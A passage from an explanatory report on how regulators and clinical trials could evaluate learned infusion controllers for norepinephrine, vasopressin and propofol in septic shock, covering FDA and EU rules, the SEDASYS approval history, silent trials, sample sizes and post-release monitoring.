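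| Offers three norepinephrine doses from arterial pressure | Almost certainly | Fails criteria 1 and 4 |

The AI Clinician's four-hour decisions in septic shock look urgent enough to bring it under FDA regulation, though a developer might argue otherwise. The FDA would regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency hasn't said how far ahead software must predict to escape regulation.

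Some sedation software might qualify for the exemption, such as a program that suggests once a day which sedatives to consider, using scores that nurses have recorded. It would still have to explain its method, data and validation results in plain language, and flag missing inputs. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases counts as a device partly because the doctor can't see which variables influenced its recommendation. A neural network that displayed only its estimated value for each sedative would have the same problem. Meeting the disclosure rules wouldn't make the software safe, since the experiments gave little sign that explanations help doctors catch bad doses.

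Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the revision put innovation ahead of patient safety. The revision changes little for infusion software, because software that gives time-critical advice is still regulated as a device.

### What the FDA asks of a closed-loop controller

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. Its examples include systems that change blood-pressure drugs in response to measured pressure and anaesthetics in response to brain waves. Like those in the decision-support guidance, its recommendations aren't binding.

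#### Hazards and fallback modes

The FDA asks companies to look for hazards in the patient, the device and the user. For the patient, companies should describe how much responses vary, how long the drug takes to work and which other treatments might interfere. If one controller adjusts a blood-pressure drug and another adjusts a sedative, companies should study how the two affect each other. They should also identify where the controller differs from normal care, for example by using one measurement where a clinician would assess the whole patient.

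Device hazards include false readings, delays, lost connections and cyberattacks. A pressure monitor that is accurate enough for a nurse may not be accurate enough for a controller, so the monitor's authorisation alone doesn't show that it is suitable for this use. The controller should detect faults and switch to a fallback mode that leaves the user enough time to respond. For instance, if a sensor disconnects, the device could continue the infusion at a predetermined rate while it alerts the user.

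The FDA recommends that companies consider limits on the dose, the total amount given, the rate of change and how far the measured value may overshoot. It also expects the device to follow the drug's label. The agency gives no numerical limits for norepinephrine or propofol, so each company has to justify its own.

The hazards listed for users include automation bias, reduced awareness of the patient's condition and loss of skill. A controller can mask a patient's deterioration by keeping the measurement steady, so the FDA recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms if necessary.

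#### Testing

Companies can test a controller in several ways before it treats patients. In fully virtual testing, software simulates the patient, sensor and pump. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the real device treats a simulated patient, which can expose pump delays and connection faults. Animal studies can examine risks that neither method captures, but the company has to justify its choice of animal and explain how the animal's response differs from a person's.

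The FDA expects the model used to evaluate a controller to generally differ from the one used to design it. It also recommends checking the evaluation model against data that was not used to build it. Both steps would reduce the advantage a learned controller gets from being tested on the kind of simulated patient it trained on.

If the device's instructions rely on a person, such as a nurse, to notice danger and step in, the company should provide test results showing that people do this reliably enough. The FDA accepts that simulations may miss some of the errors people make, so companies may also need to study staff using the device on real patients.

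The guidance gives much less detail on clinical trials and machine learning. It makes no specific recommendations on trial design because the devices and their risks vary so much. For a learned controller, companies should describe the model, the training process and how well the training patients represent the intended patients. They should then discuss their test plan with the agency early. These steps are sensible but can't rule out unmeasured confounding.

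If a controller's hand-written rules come from a study that adjusted an infusion once an hour, and the controller will adjust it more often, the company should examine what the faster updates could change. The same would apply to a policy learned from four-hour records if it changed a pump every few minutes.

### Can the policy keep learning?

Retraining can change a policy's doses, so a company might normally need new authorisation for each version. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it agree some changes with the FDA in advance. The company can then make those changes without a new application, but other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*,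 2024) and another final version in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. For a norepinephrine advisory system, an invented plan might look like this:

- **Modification:** retrain the policy every six months on new patients from the same hospitals, keeping the same inputs and dose limits.
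- **Method:** test each version on patients it hasn't seen and on simulated faults, and reject it if it recommends more forbidden doses than the current version.
- **Impact:** check whether doses have changed for frail patients or those on several drugs, and explain how to restore the old version.

This structure suits a policy that stays fixed between tested releases. A policy that is updated after every patient would be much harder to fit into it, because nobody would have tested the version that treats the next patient. The company would have to show in advance that every change the learning process could make was acceptable.

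Engineers may be able to test adaptive software fully before release when it adjusts only a few numbers. The propofol controller in Ghent, for example, refitted a dose-response curve to each patient. Engineers could test such a controller across the full range of plausible curves. They couldn't do the same for a large neural network that could change its dose for any kind of patient.

Continual learning also becomes harder if clinicians usually follow the policy, because new records will then contain fewer examples of other doses and less evidence about whether those doses would have been better. A plan for retraining an advisory system is unlikely to cover connecting it to a pump.

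### The main technical standards

The FDA's closed-loop guidance relies heavily on international standards. Developers of medical software also commonly use IEC 62304, which covers the software's whole life.

| Standard | Subject | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Closed-loop controllers | Define how quickly and accurately the controller responds, analyse disturbances, provide a fallback mode and log what happens |
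| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Identify hazards, estimate and control their risks, and keep checking that the controls work |
| IEC 62304 | Medical software | Document development, testing and maintenance, with more work where a failure could kill or seriously injure |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Alarms | Design and test alarms that alert staff to hazardous conditions |
| ISO 13485 | Quality management | Control how the company designs, makes and changes its devices |
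| ASME V&V 40 | Computer models | Show that a simulation is credible enough for its particular use |

Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated ISO 13485. None of these standards specifies the best dose of norepinephrine. A team could follow all six and still build a controller that accurately carries out a harmful policy, if the team's hazard analysis missed a fault in the reward function.

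### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with the strictest assessment for class III. Rule 11 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or above, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Vasopressor advice in septic shock probably meets the class III criterion. Rule 22 puts treatment devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they manage the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. An advisory system and a pump controller could therefore both be in class III, though each would still need evidence for its own use.

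The AI Act also requires companies to manage the risks of a high-risk AI system throughout its life and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. For a norepinephrine controller, a compliant stop button would have to switch the pump to a fallback rate or hand control to a clinician.

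These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** for "stand-alone" systems in fields such as employment and education.
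- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

The word "stand-alone" is misleading here. Dosing software that runs on an ordinary computer is still a medical device, so the later date should apply to it.

The requirements may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation still applies to learned controllers.

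The United Kingdom regulates dosing software mainly through its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. These regulations are based on older EU directives, so the EU classes described above don't automatically apply. Britain has no general equivalent of the AI Act.

### SEDASYS: an authorised propofol system

Regulators can authorise a device for a narrow use, as they did with SEDASYS. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed it to let a doctor and nurse give propofol during routine examinations of the bowel or upper digestive tract without an anaesthetist running the sedation. The system used hand-designed rules, not reinforcement learning.

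FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how SEDASYS, a propofol sedation system, worked. The clinician entered a maintenance rate, and the system calculated a first dose and gave it over three minutes. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. The starting maintenance rate couldn't exceed 75 µg/kg/min, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases.

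The system could reduce propofol by itself, but only a clinician could increase it. If oxygen levels or breathing began to worsen, the system paused the infusion and later restarted it at a lower rate. If the problem became serious, it stopped the infusion until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure triggered an alarm but did not change the infusion, because the cause might be a reflex reaction to the procedure rather than too much propofol.

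#### From refusal to approval

The company tested the system in two early studies with 96 patients. An anaesthetist operated it at first, then watched while a doctor and nurse did. Thirty-seven patients stopped breathing at least once, and five had a drop in blood oxygen. The FDA judged that these studies provided enough evidence of safety to run the main trial without an anaesthetist present.

In 2007, that trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight sites to SEDASYS or the usual combination of a benzodiazepine and an opioid. The main outcome combined how far, how long and how often blood oxygen fell too low. Effectiveness was secondary because the FDA already accepted that propofol worked at these doses.

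In May 2009, an FDA advisory panel backed approval of Sedasys, J&J's computer-assisted sedation system, provided that the label required a three-person team (The Gray Sheet, *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*). The FDA nevertheless refused approval, and the company appealed. The Gray Sheet's *J&J/Ethicon Endo-Surgery's Sedasys* (2010) reports that the system gained approval in Europe and Canada in May 2010, while the US appeal continued.

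The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, more than 11 years after the company's first formal request to the agency. The approval covered only adults who were healthy or had mild disease, although the trial had also allowed people with severe disease. *FDA Approves Sedasys Computer-Assisted System for GI Propofol Sedation*, from Becker's ASC, reports that the company would offer the system only to facilities where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available.

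The FDA continued to review the system after approving it. In October 2014, it accepted a plan for a post-approval study, according to beudamed's *P080009 S002*, a copy of the agency's record. In March 2016, it approved changes to fix software faults, according to beudamed's *P080009 S012*. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the system that year, apparently because of weak sales.

#### What it means for intensive care

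The FDA authorised a device that changed a propofol infusion without a clinician ordering each change. But the approval covered short procedures in fairly healthy people, so it gives no evidence about running a sedative for days in a ventilated patient with septic shock. The main outcome, oxygen level, would also be a less suitable measure in such a patient, because a ventilator can keep oxygen normal while too much propofol lowers blood pressure.

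The company also had an easier claim to prove than many reinforcement-learning researchers would, because it could rely on existing evidence that propofol sedates people and concentrate on whether its system delivered the drug safely. Developers of a controller that only keeps MAP near a doctor's chosen target might take a similar approach. Researchers who claim that their policy saves lives by choosing better targets or doses would need evidence that it does.

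The withdrawal is weak evidence about safety, because a product can fail when hospitals don't want to buy it or when it doesn't save enough staff time. Poor sales don't show that the FDA was wrong to approve the product.

### Has any regulator authorised a learned controller?

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have authorised a reinforcement-learning controller for sedatives or vasopressors. The evidence for this is indirect. The only known human test of such a controller is the 2014 volunteer study, and a class III device would normally need much more clinical evidence.

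A company could still have obtained authorisation without publishing its research. Ruling that out would mean searching the US, EU and UK device registers and then checking how each relevant product works, since a register entry may describe a controller's purpose without disclosing how its developers trained it.

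## What trials and monitoring would justify bedside use?

Regulators leave much of the design of clinical trials to developers, who must judge when a dosing policy is ready for its next test. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) proposes six steps, from defining the problem to routine use. The steps and questions in the table are Zhao's, and the other two columns apply them to drug infusions.

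| Step | Question | What it can miss | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the measurements, doses and reward fit the clinical problem? | Misleading records behind a sensible design | Clinicians find that the reward allows a harmful trade |
| Identification | Can old records support the comparison? | An influence on dosing that nobody thought of | Few similar patients received the recommended doses |
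| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Confounding that affects every estimator | An absurd policy, such as never treating, scores as well |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A change that nobody tried | The benefit depends on one choice of reward, or one group does worse |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Rare harms, and problems that develop later | Staff fail to catch unsafe doses, or patients do worse |
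| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Small harms hidden by changes in the patients | Harm passes a limit set before release |

Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the researchers defined the problem poorly. OVISS, the rule for starting vasopressin, would have difficulty meeting the fourth step because its link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the parts of the reward were weighted equally.

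Testing a policy on records from another hospital doesn't complete that step either, because a policy changes the condition of the patients it later treats. OVISS, for example, would start vasopressin in far more patients than clinicians do. A unit that followed it would have many patients on vasopressin and little norepinephrine, a combination that is uncommon in existing records. Zhao therefore treats a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested.

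The fifth step is too broad to serve as a single test because it includes silent trials, limited use by clinicians and randomised trials, which provide very different evidence. Zhao partly solves this with an "evidence card" on which researchers name the highest stage they have reached. For the AI Clinician, that would currently be "external validation", since XP1 and XP2 appear to have no published results.

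Zhao proposed the ladder in a targeted narrative review, following references from earlier surveys and guidelines rather than searching systematically for every study. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested whether policies that pass all six steps are safer than those that skip some.

### What the reporting guidelines add

Reporting guidelines cover the prospective step in more detail. Panels of experts voted on their contents, so they draw on more people's judgment than a review by one author. They specify what researchers should report, but they don't define which results are good enough to continue.

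*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting the first small studies in which AI advice affects patients' care. It concentrates on safety, how staff use the system and whether a larger trial is feasible. A comparison group is optional because these studies are usually too small to establish whether a system works. Developers may improve the system during the study if they do so safely and report the changes. DECIDE-AI covers software that supports clinicians rather than replacing them, so it suits a system that prompts clinicians about vasopressin but not a controller that runs a pump by itself.

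For randomised trials, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI) adds 15 items to the standard checklist for protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI), by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), adds 14 to the checklist for results. It lists closed-loop titration of drug infusions as one kind of output, so it covers controllers as well as software that gives advice. It does not cover software that keeps learning from new data.

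Both checklists cover which version of the software the trial used, how it handled bad or missing data, how its output affected treatment, and whether the team looked for errors. In the CONSORT-AI vote, the first wording of the item on bad data got 77%, below the 80% threshold, and a revised version got 97%. This item may be the most important one for an infusion controller, since a fallen pressure sensor can make a good policy give the wrong dose.

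*SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) have since updated the general checklists behind these two, so a new trial should combine the AI items with the new versions.

Reports of AI trials often leave out details that matter for a dosing policy. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* examined 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the reporting requirements, but many didn't state the software version or refer to a protocol. Without a version number, readers can't tell which version of a policy the trial tested.

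The success rate of AI trials in other areas of medicine is a poor guide to how trials of infusion controllers will turn out. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reports positive main results in 70 of 86 trials, but the field concentrates on medical imaging. It is much easier to show that a system finds more polyps during a colonoscopy than that it improves outcomes in septic shock.

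### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data while the treating staff can't see its output. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts a blocked kidney in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed since development. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

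For an infusion policy, a silent trial can measure:

- how often inputs are missing, late or implausible
- how often the recommended dose breaks a limit or jumps suddenly
- how far the doses differ from the clinicians', especially for the sickest patients
- whether doctors who aren't treating the patient consider the doses safe

Before the trial begins, developers should set the limits at which it would stop. For example, they could stop it if any dose above the ceiling gets past the software's checks, or if lactate results regularly arrive too late to use.

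A silent trial can't show benefit because the patients receive the clinicians' doses. If the software recommends norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min but the nurse gives 0.12 and the patient recovers, nobody knows what would have happened at 0.20. Diagnostic software is easier to test silently because later scans or surgery can show whether its prediction was correct.

The problem grows with each decision. Ten minutes later, the software is using data from a patient who received 0.12, so the trial never tests what it would do after its own first dose. Silent running suits closed-loop controllers even less. A PID controller, for instance, would keep adding to its integral term because the pressure isn't responding to its commands, and its calculated rate could climb to the maximum. Engineers can use live signals to test whether the controller detects bad readings, but they need a simulated circulation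 to test its dosing.

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials that measure a short-term outcome related to the clinical outcome of interest. This works for testing predictions, but in a silent trial of an infusion controller, the short-term outcome also depends on the dose the clinician gave.

Few published silent trials have measured much beyond technical accuracy. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found 75 such evaluations in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the software's output against what clinicians found in the patients. No formal guidelines existed for running silent trials, though a project called CANAIRI is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The project's lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials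 to become mandatory.

### What should a live trial measure?

Time in the target range is the quickest outcome to measure. It could support a claim that a device holds blood pressure steady, but not a claim that it saves lives.

Delirium matters to patients, and better sedation could plausibly reduce it. But staff can't assess delirium in someone too deeply sedated to respond, so a controller could appear to prevent it by keeping patients unconscious. Counting days alive with neither delirium nor coma avoids this problem. Assessors should also not know which patients had the controller, because some signs of delirium are a matter of judgement.

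Days on the ventilator have a similar flaw, since a patient who dies early uses few of them. Researchers often count ventilator-free days instead and give zero to anyone who dies, but that can still hide deaths. Suppose 40 of 100 patients die under usual care and the survivors average 18 ventilator-free days, so the average for all 100 is 10.8. If 43 die under the new policy and the survivors average 20 days, the overall average rises to 11.4 despite three more deaths. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (2026), the report of the ARISE FLUIDS trial, used days alive and out of hospital, which can hide deaths in the same way.

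Mortality is the most important outcome and is hard to misinterpret, but a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a realistic change in it. Any trial with a different main outcome should still report deaths separately.

### How many patients?

The usual approximation for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. A baseline mortality of 40% is realistic for septic shock, judging by the hospital records that Kalimouttou and colleagues used. To detect a fall from 40% to 37%, the calculation is

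7.84 × (0.240 + 0.233) ÷ 0.03² = about 4,100 patients per arm

That is about 8,200 patients in total. VASSPR, the trial of two vasopressin thresholds, enrolled 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals. It started in February 2024 and was planned to finish in July 2026, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. At that pace, enrolling 8,200 patients would take about five years.

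A pilot with 150 patients in each arm would have only about an 8% chance of detecting the same fall. The chance would reach 80% only if mortality fell from 40% to about 25%, far more than anyone should expect from better timing of one drug. If mortality was 40% in both arms, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 11 percentage points lower with the controller to 11 points higher.

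The Cleveland Clinic's CASPER pilot is about this size and has a more achievable aim. It prompts doctors to start vasopressin when norepinephrine is between 10 and 20 µg/min in one group and between 20 and 35 µg/min in the other, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The pilot mainly tests whether these prompts lead the two groups to start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. Other outcomes include deaths in intensive care and in hospital, according to the trial's listing on Power, but 300 patients are too few to determine whether earlier vasopressin affects either.

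#### When no harm appears

A pilot with no serious events can be falsely reassuring. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no events in 300 patients is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year would expect about ten serious events among them.

The rule of three approximates this calculation by dividing 3 by the number of patients. Only patients who received the new treatment count, so a 300-patient trial with two equal arms can rule out rates above about 2%, but not lower ones. With 15 patients, the number in the propofol volunteer study, the exact limit is 18%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 treated patients without an event.

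Some patients in septic shock will have serious events whatever treatment they receive, so researchers have to define in advance which events they would attribute to the controller, such as a dangerously low MAP after it cut norepinephrine. For complications that also occur without the controller, they need a comparison group. Detecting a rise in atrial fibrillation from 3% to 7%, the difference in the earlier blood-pressure trial, would take about 460 patients per arm.

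### Patients, units or months

Randomising individual patients gives the most information from a given number of patients. But a doctor who sees the software recommend early vasopressin for one patient may start it earlier for the next, even if that patient is in the control group. This *contamination* makes the groups more alike. If 30% of control patients get the treatment the software would have recommended, a 3-percentage-point fall in mortality would appear as 2.1 points, and the trial would need about 8,400 patients per arm instead of 4,100.

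Randomising whole units reduces contamination, provided that staff don't move between them. However, patients in the same unit share staff and local habits, so each additional patient adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ (rho) measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.49, and 4,100 patients per arm becomes about 6,100. The trial also needs many units, because with only four, one unusually good hospital could decide the result.

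Units can instead switch between the system and usual care, as the VASSPR hospitals did each month. Comparing each unit with itself removes much of the difference between hospitals. If outcomes in different months are nearly as similar as outcomes within the same month, the factor could fall to about 1.1. But staff remember what they learned in the previous month. Researchers could leave a gap between periods, or check whether control-month doses drift towards the software's recommendations as the trial goes on.

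Randomising patients is more attractive for a closed-loop controller because nurses treating the control group can't copy a pump that adjusts itself every few seconds the way they could copy the idea of starting vasopressin early. Staff might still learn to watch blood pressure more closely, so researchers should record how staff titrate drugs in the control group.

Researchers can also randomise individual decisions, showing advice at some moments and hiding it at others. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, works well for health apps that send frequent messages. In intensive care, it could test whether advice changes the next prescription or mean arterial pressure over the next hour. It can't easily measure the effect on survival, because each patient's clinicians would see advice for only some decisions.

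### A prompt and a pump

Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. By that standard, a controller that runs a propofol infusion by itself would need much more evidence than a prompt to start vasopressin.

| | Vasopressin prompt | Autonomous propofol control |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Suggests starting a drug, perhaps once per patient | Changes the rate repeatedly, possibly for days |
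| Before live use | A silent trial and a review of unsafe prompts | Tests of the real pump with false BIS readings, lost signals and simulated falls in blood pressure |
| First live study | Doctors accept or decline each prompt, and researchers record why | Short sessions with a clinician at the bedside, then nights and longer infusions |
| Main trial | Survival, if the developer claims that the prompt saves lives | Sedation, low blood pressure, delirium and ventilator time, with deaths reported separately |
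| Evidence on rare harm | Can build up partly during supervised use | Should exist before staff leave the device unattended |

An advisory trial can leave doctors free to reject its recommendations. Veeva's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (VASSPR) explains that the clinical team could enter an order for the recommended threshold or choose another strategy. By contrast, the propofol controller tested in volunteers made decisions too often for a clinician to approve each one. A hospital that wants to run such a device overnight without a clinician at the bedside might reasonably ask for results from 3,000 patients without a serious device-related event.

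A developer needn't show that a propofol controller saves lives if it only keeps sedation at the doctor's target, but proving that it doesn't increase deaths is no easier. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a trial would need about 4,200 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-percentage-point rise in mortality. The developer could avoid such a large trial by seeking approval only for lower-risk patients, as the makers of SEDASYS did.

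### After release

A trial tests one version of a system in particular hospitals over a limited period, but patients, staff and guidelines change afterwards. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues warn that even small software updates after release can have serious safety consequences, and call for a robust surveillance plan. Yet *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed systems, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them.

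#### Changes in patients and practice

Hospitals should track inputs and doses as well as outcomes, because deaths accumulate slowly and have many causes. The 2026 sepsis guidelines suggest a lower MAP target for patients aged 65 and over. A policy trained on records from before that change might keep recommending norepinephrine for an older patient whose pressure meets the new target. A new syringe concentration could be more dangerous if the software still assumed the old one, because every calculated dose would be wrong by the same factor. A sudden shift in average doses could reveal the mistake within hours.

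#### Overrides

The share of recommendations that clinicians reject is hard to interpret. A fall from 30% to 10% could mean that the advice has improved or that staff have stopped checking it. Hospitals need to record why clinicians override a dose and what they give instead. Independent clinicians should also review a random sample of accepted doses, because bad advice that staff followed won't appear in the override records.

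#### Subgroup outcomes

An average can hide harm to a smaller group, such as frail patients. If a hospital treats 100 frail patients a year and their true mortality is 40%, the observed figure would usually fall between about 30% and 50% by chance, so a real rise of 5 percentage points could go unnoticed for years. Several hospitals would have to pool their results to detect such a rise. Finding no significant differences at one hospital shouldn't count as evidence that the system is equally safe for everyone.

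#### Retraining on data the system has influenced

Retraining can make the software look better than it is. Suppose clinicians follow its advice for 900 patients, 30% of whom die. They override it for another 100 because they suspect a problem the record doesn't show, and 60% of those patients die. Even if the overrides did no harm, mortality in the new data is twice as high when clinicians override the software. Software retrained on these data could learn to recommend its old doses more confidently, including for patients whose doctors were right to override it.

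Monitoring records should show which version of the controller ran, what it recommended, whether a clinician saw the recommendation and what the patient received. When several doses are reasonable, developers could also hide the recommendation at random, so that they can compare care with and without it in a way that doesn't depend on which patients worried the doctors. It would be unethical to hide a warning that staff rely on to prevent serious harm.

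#### Rollback

Hospitals need a tested way to return to an earlier software version or to manual dosing. Before release, they should decide what triggers the return and who can order it at night. If the system is advisory, they can switch off the display and let clinicians continue without it. With a closed-loop controller, changing versions could suddenly change the infusion rate, so staff should normally do this between patients. If a fault makes that impossible, the pump should briefly hold its last safe rate while a nurse takes over. The earlier version may also be unsafe if the data format has changed since it last ran.

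### The cost of waiting

Demanding all this evidence has a downside, because current care isn't a safe, uniform standard. Hospitals have different titration protocols, which they could adopt without a trial of 8,200 people. In the data that Kalimouttou and colleagues used, clinicians started vasopressin in nearly half of the patients at the Boston hospital but only 20% of those in the multi-hospital eICU database. The median norepinephrine dose when they started it was 0.28 µg/kg/min in Boston and 0.68 in eICU. Differences in the patients may explain some of this gap, but it is unlikely that every hospital has found the best dose for its own patients.

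If a policy lowered mortality from 40% to 37%, every 1,000 patients treated without it would include 30 avoidable deaths. But if it raised mortality by the same amount, early adoption would cause 30 extra deaths per 1,000, and a hospital could easily fail to notice. Variation in clinicians' decisions does not show that software would choose better. VASSPR found no significant difference in survival between an early and a late vasopressin threshold, so some of the variation may do little harm. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* similarly argues that outcomes depend more on the severity of shock than on arbitrary time limits for starting the drug.

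The argument against delay is strongest for systems that do a narrow job whose results staff can see quickly, such as holding MAP near a doctor's target while a nurse is present, and much weaker for a policy that is meant to identify which dose will save a patient's life. Hospitals that want to introduce an advisory system soon can still randomise the order in which their units receive it. Every unit eventually gets the system, and the units still waiting provide a comparison.
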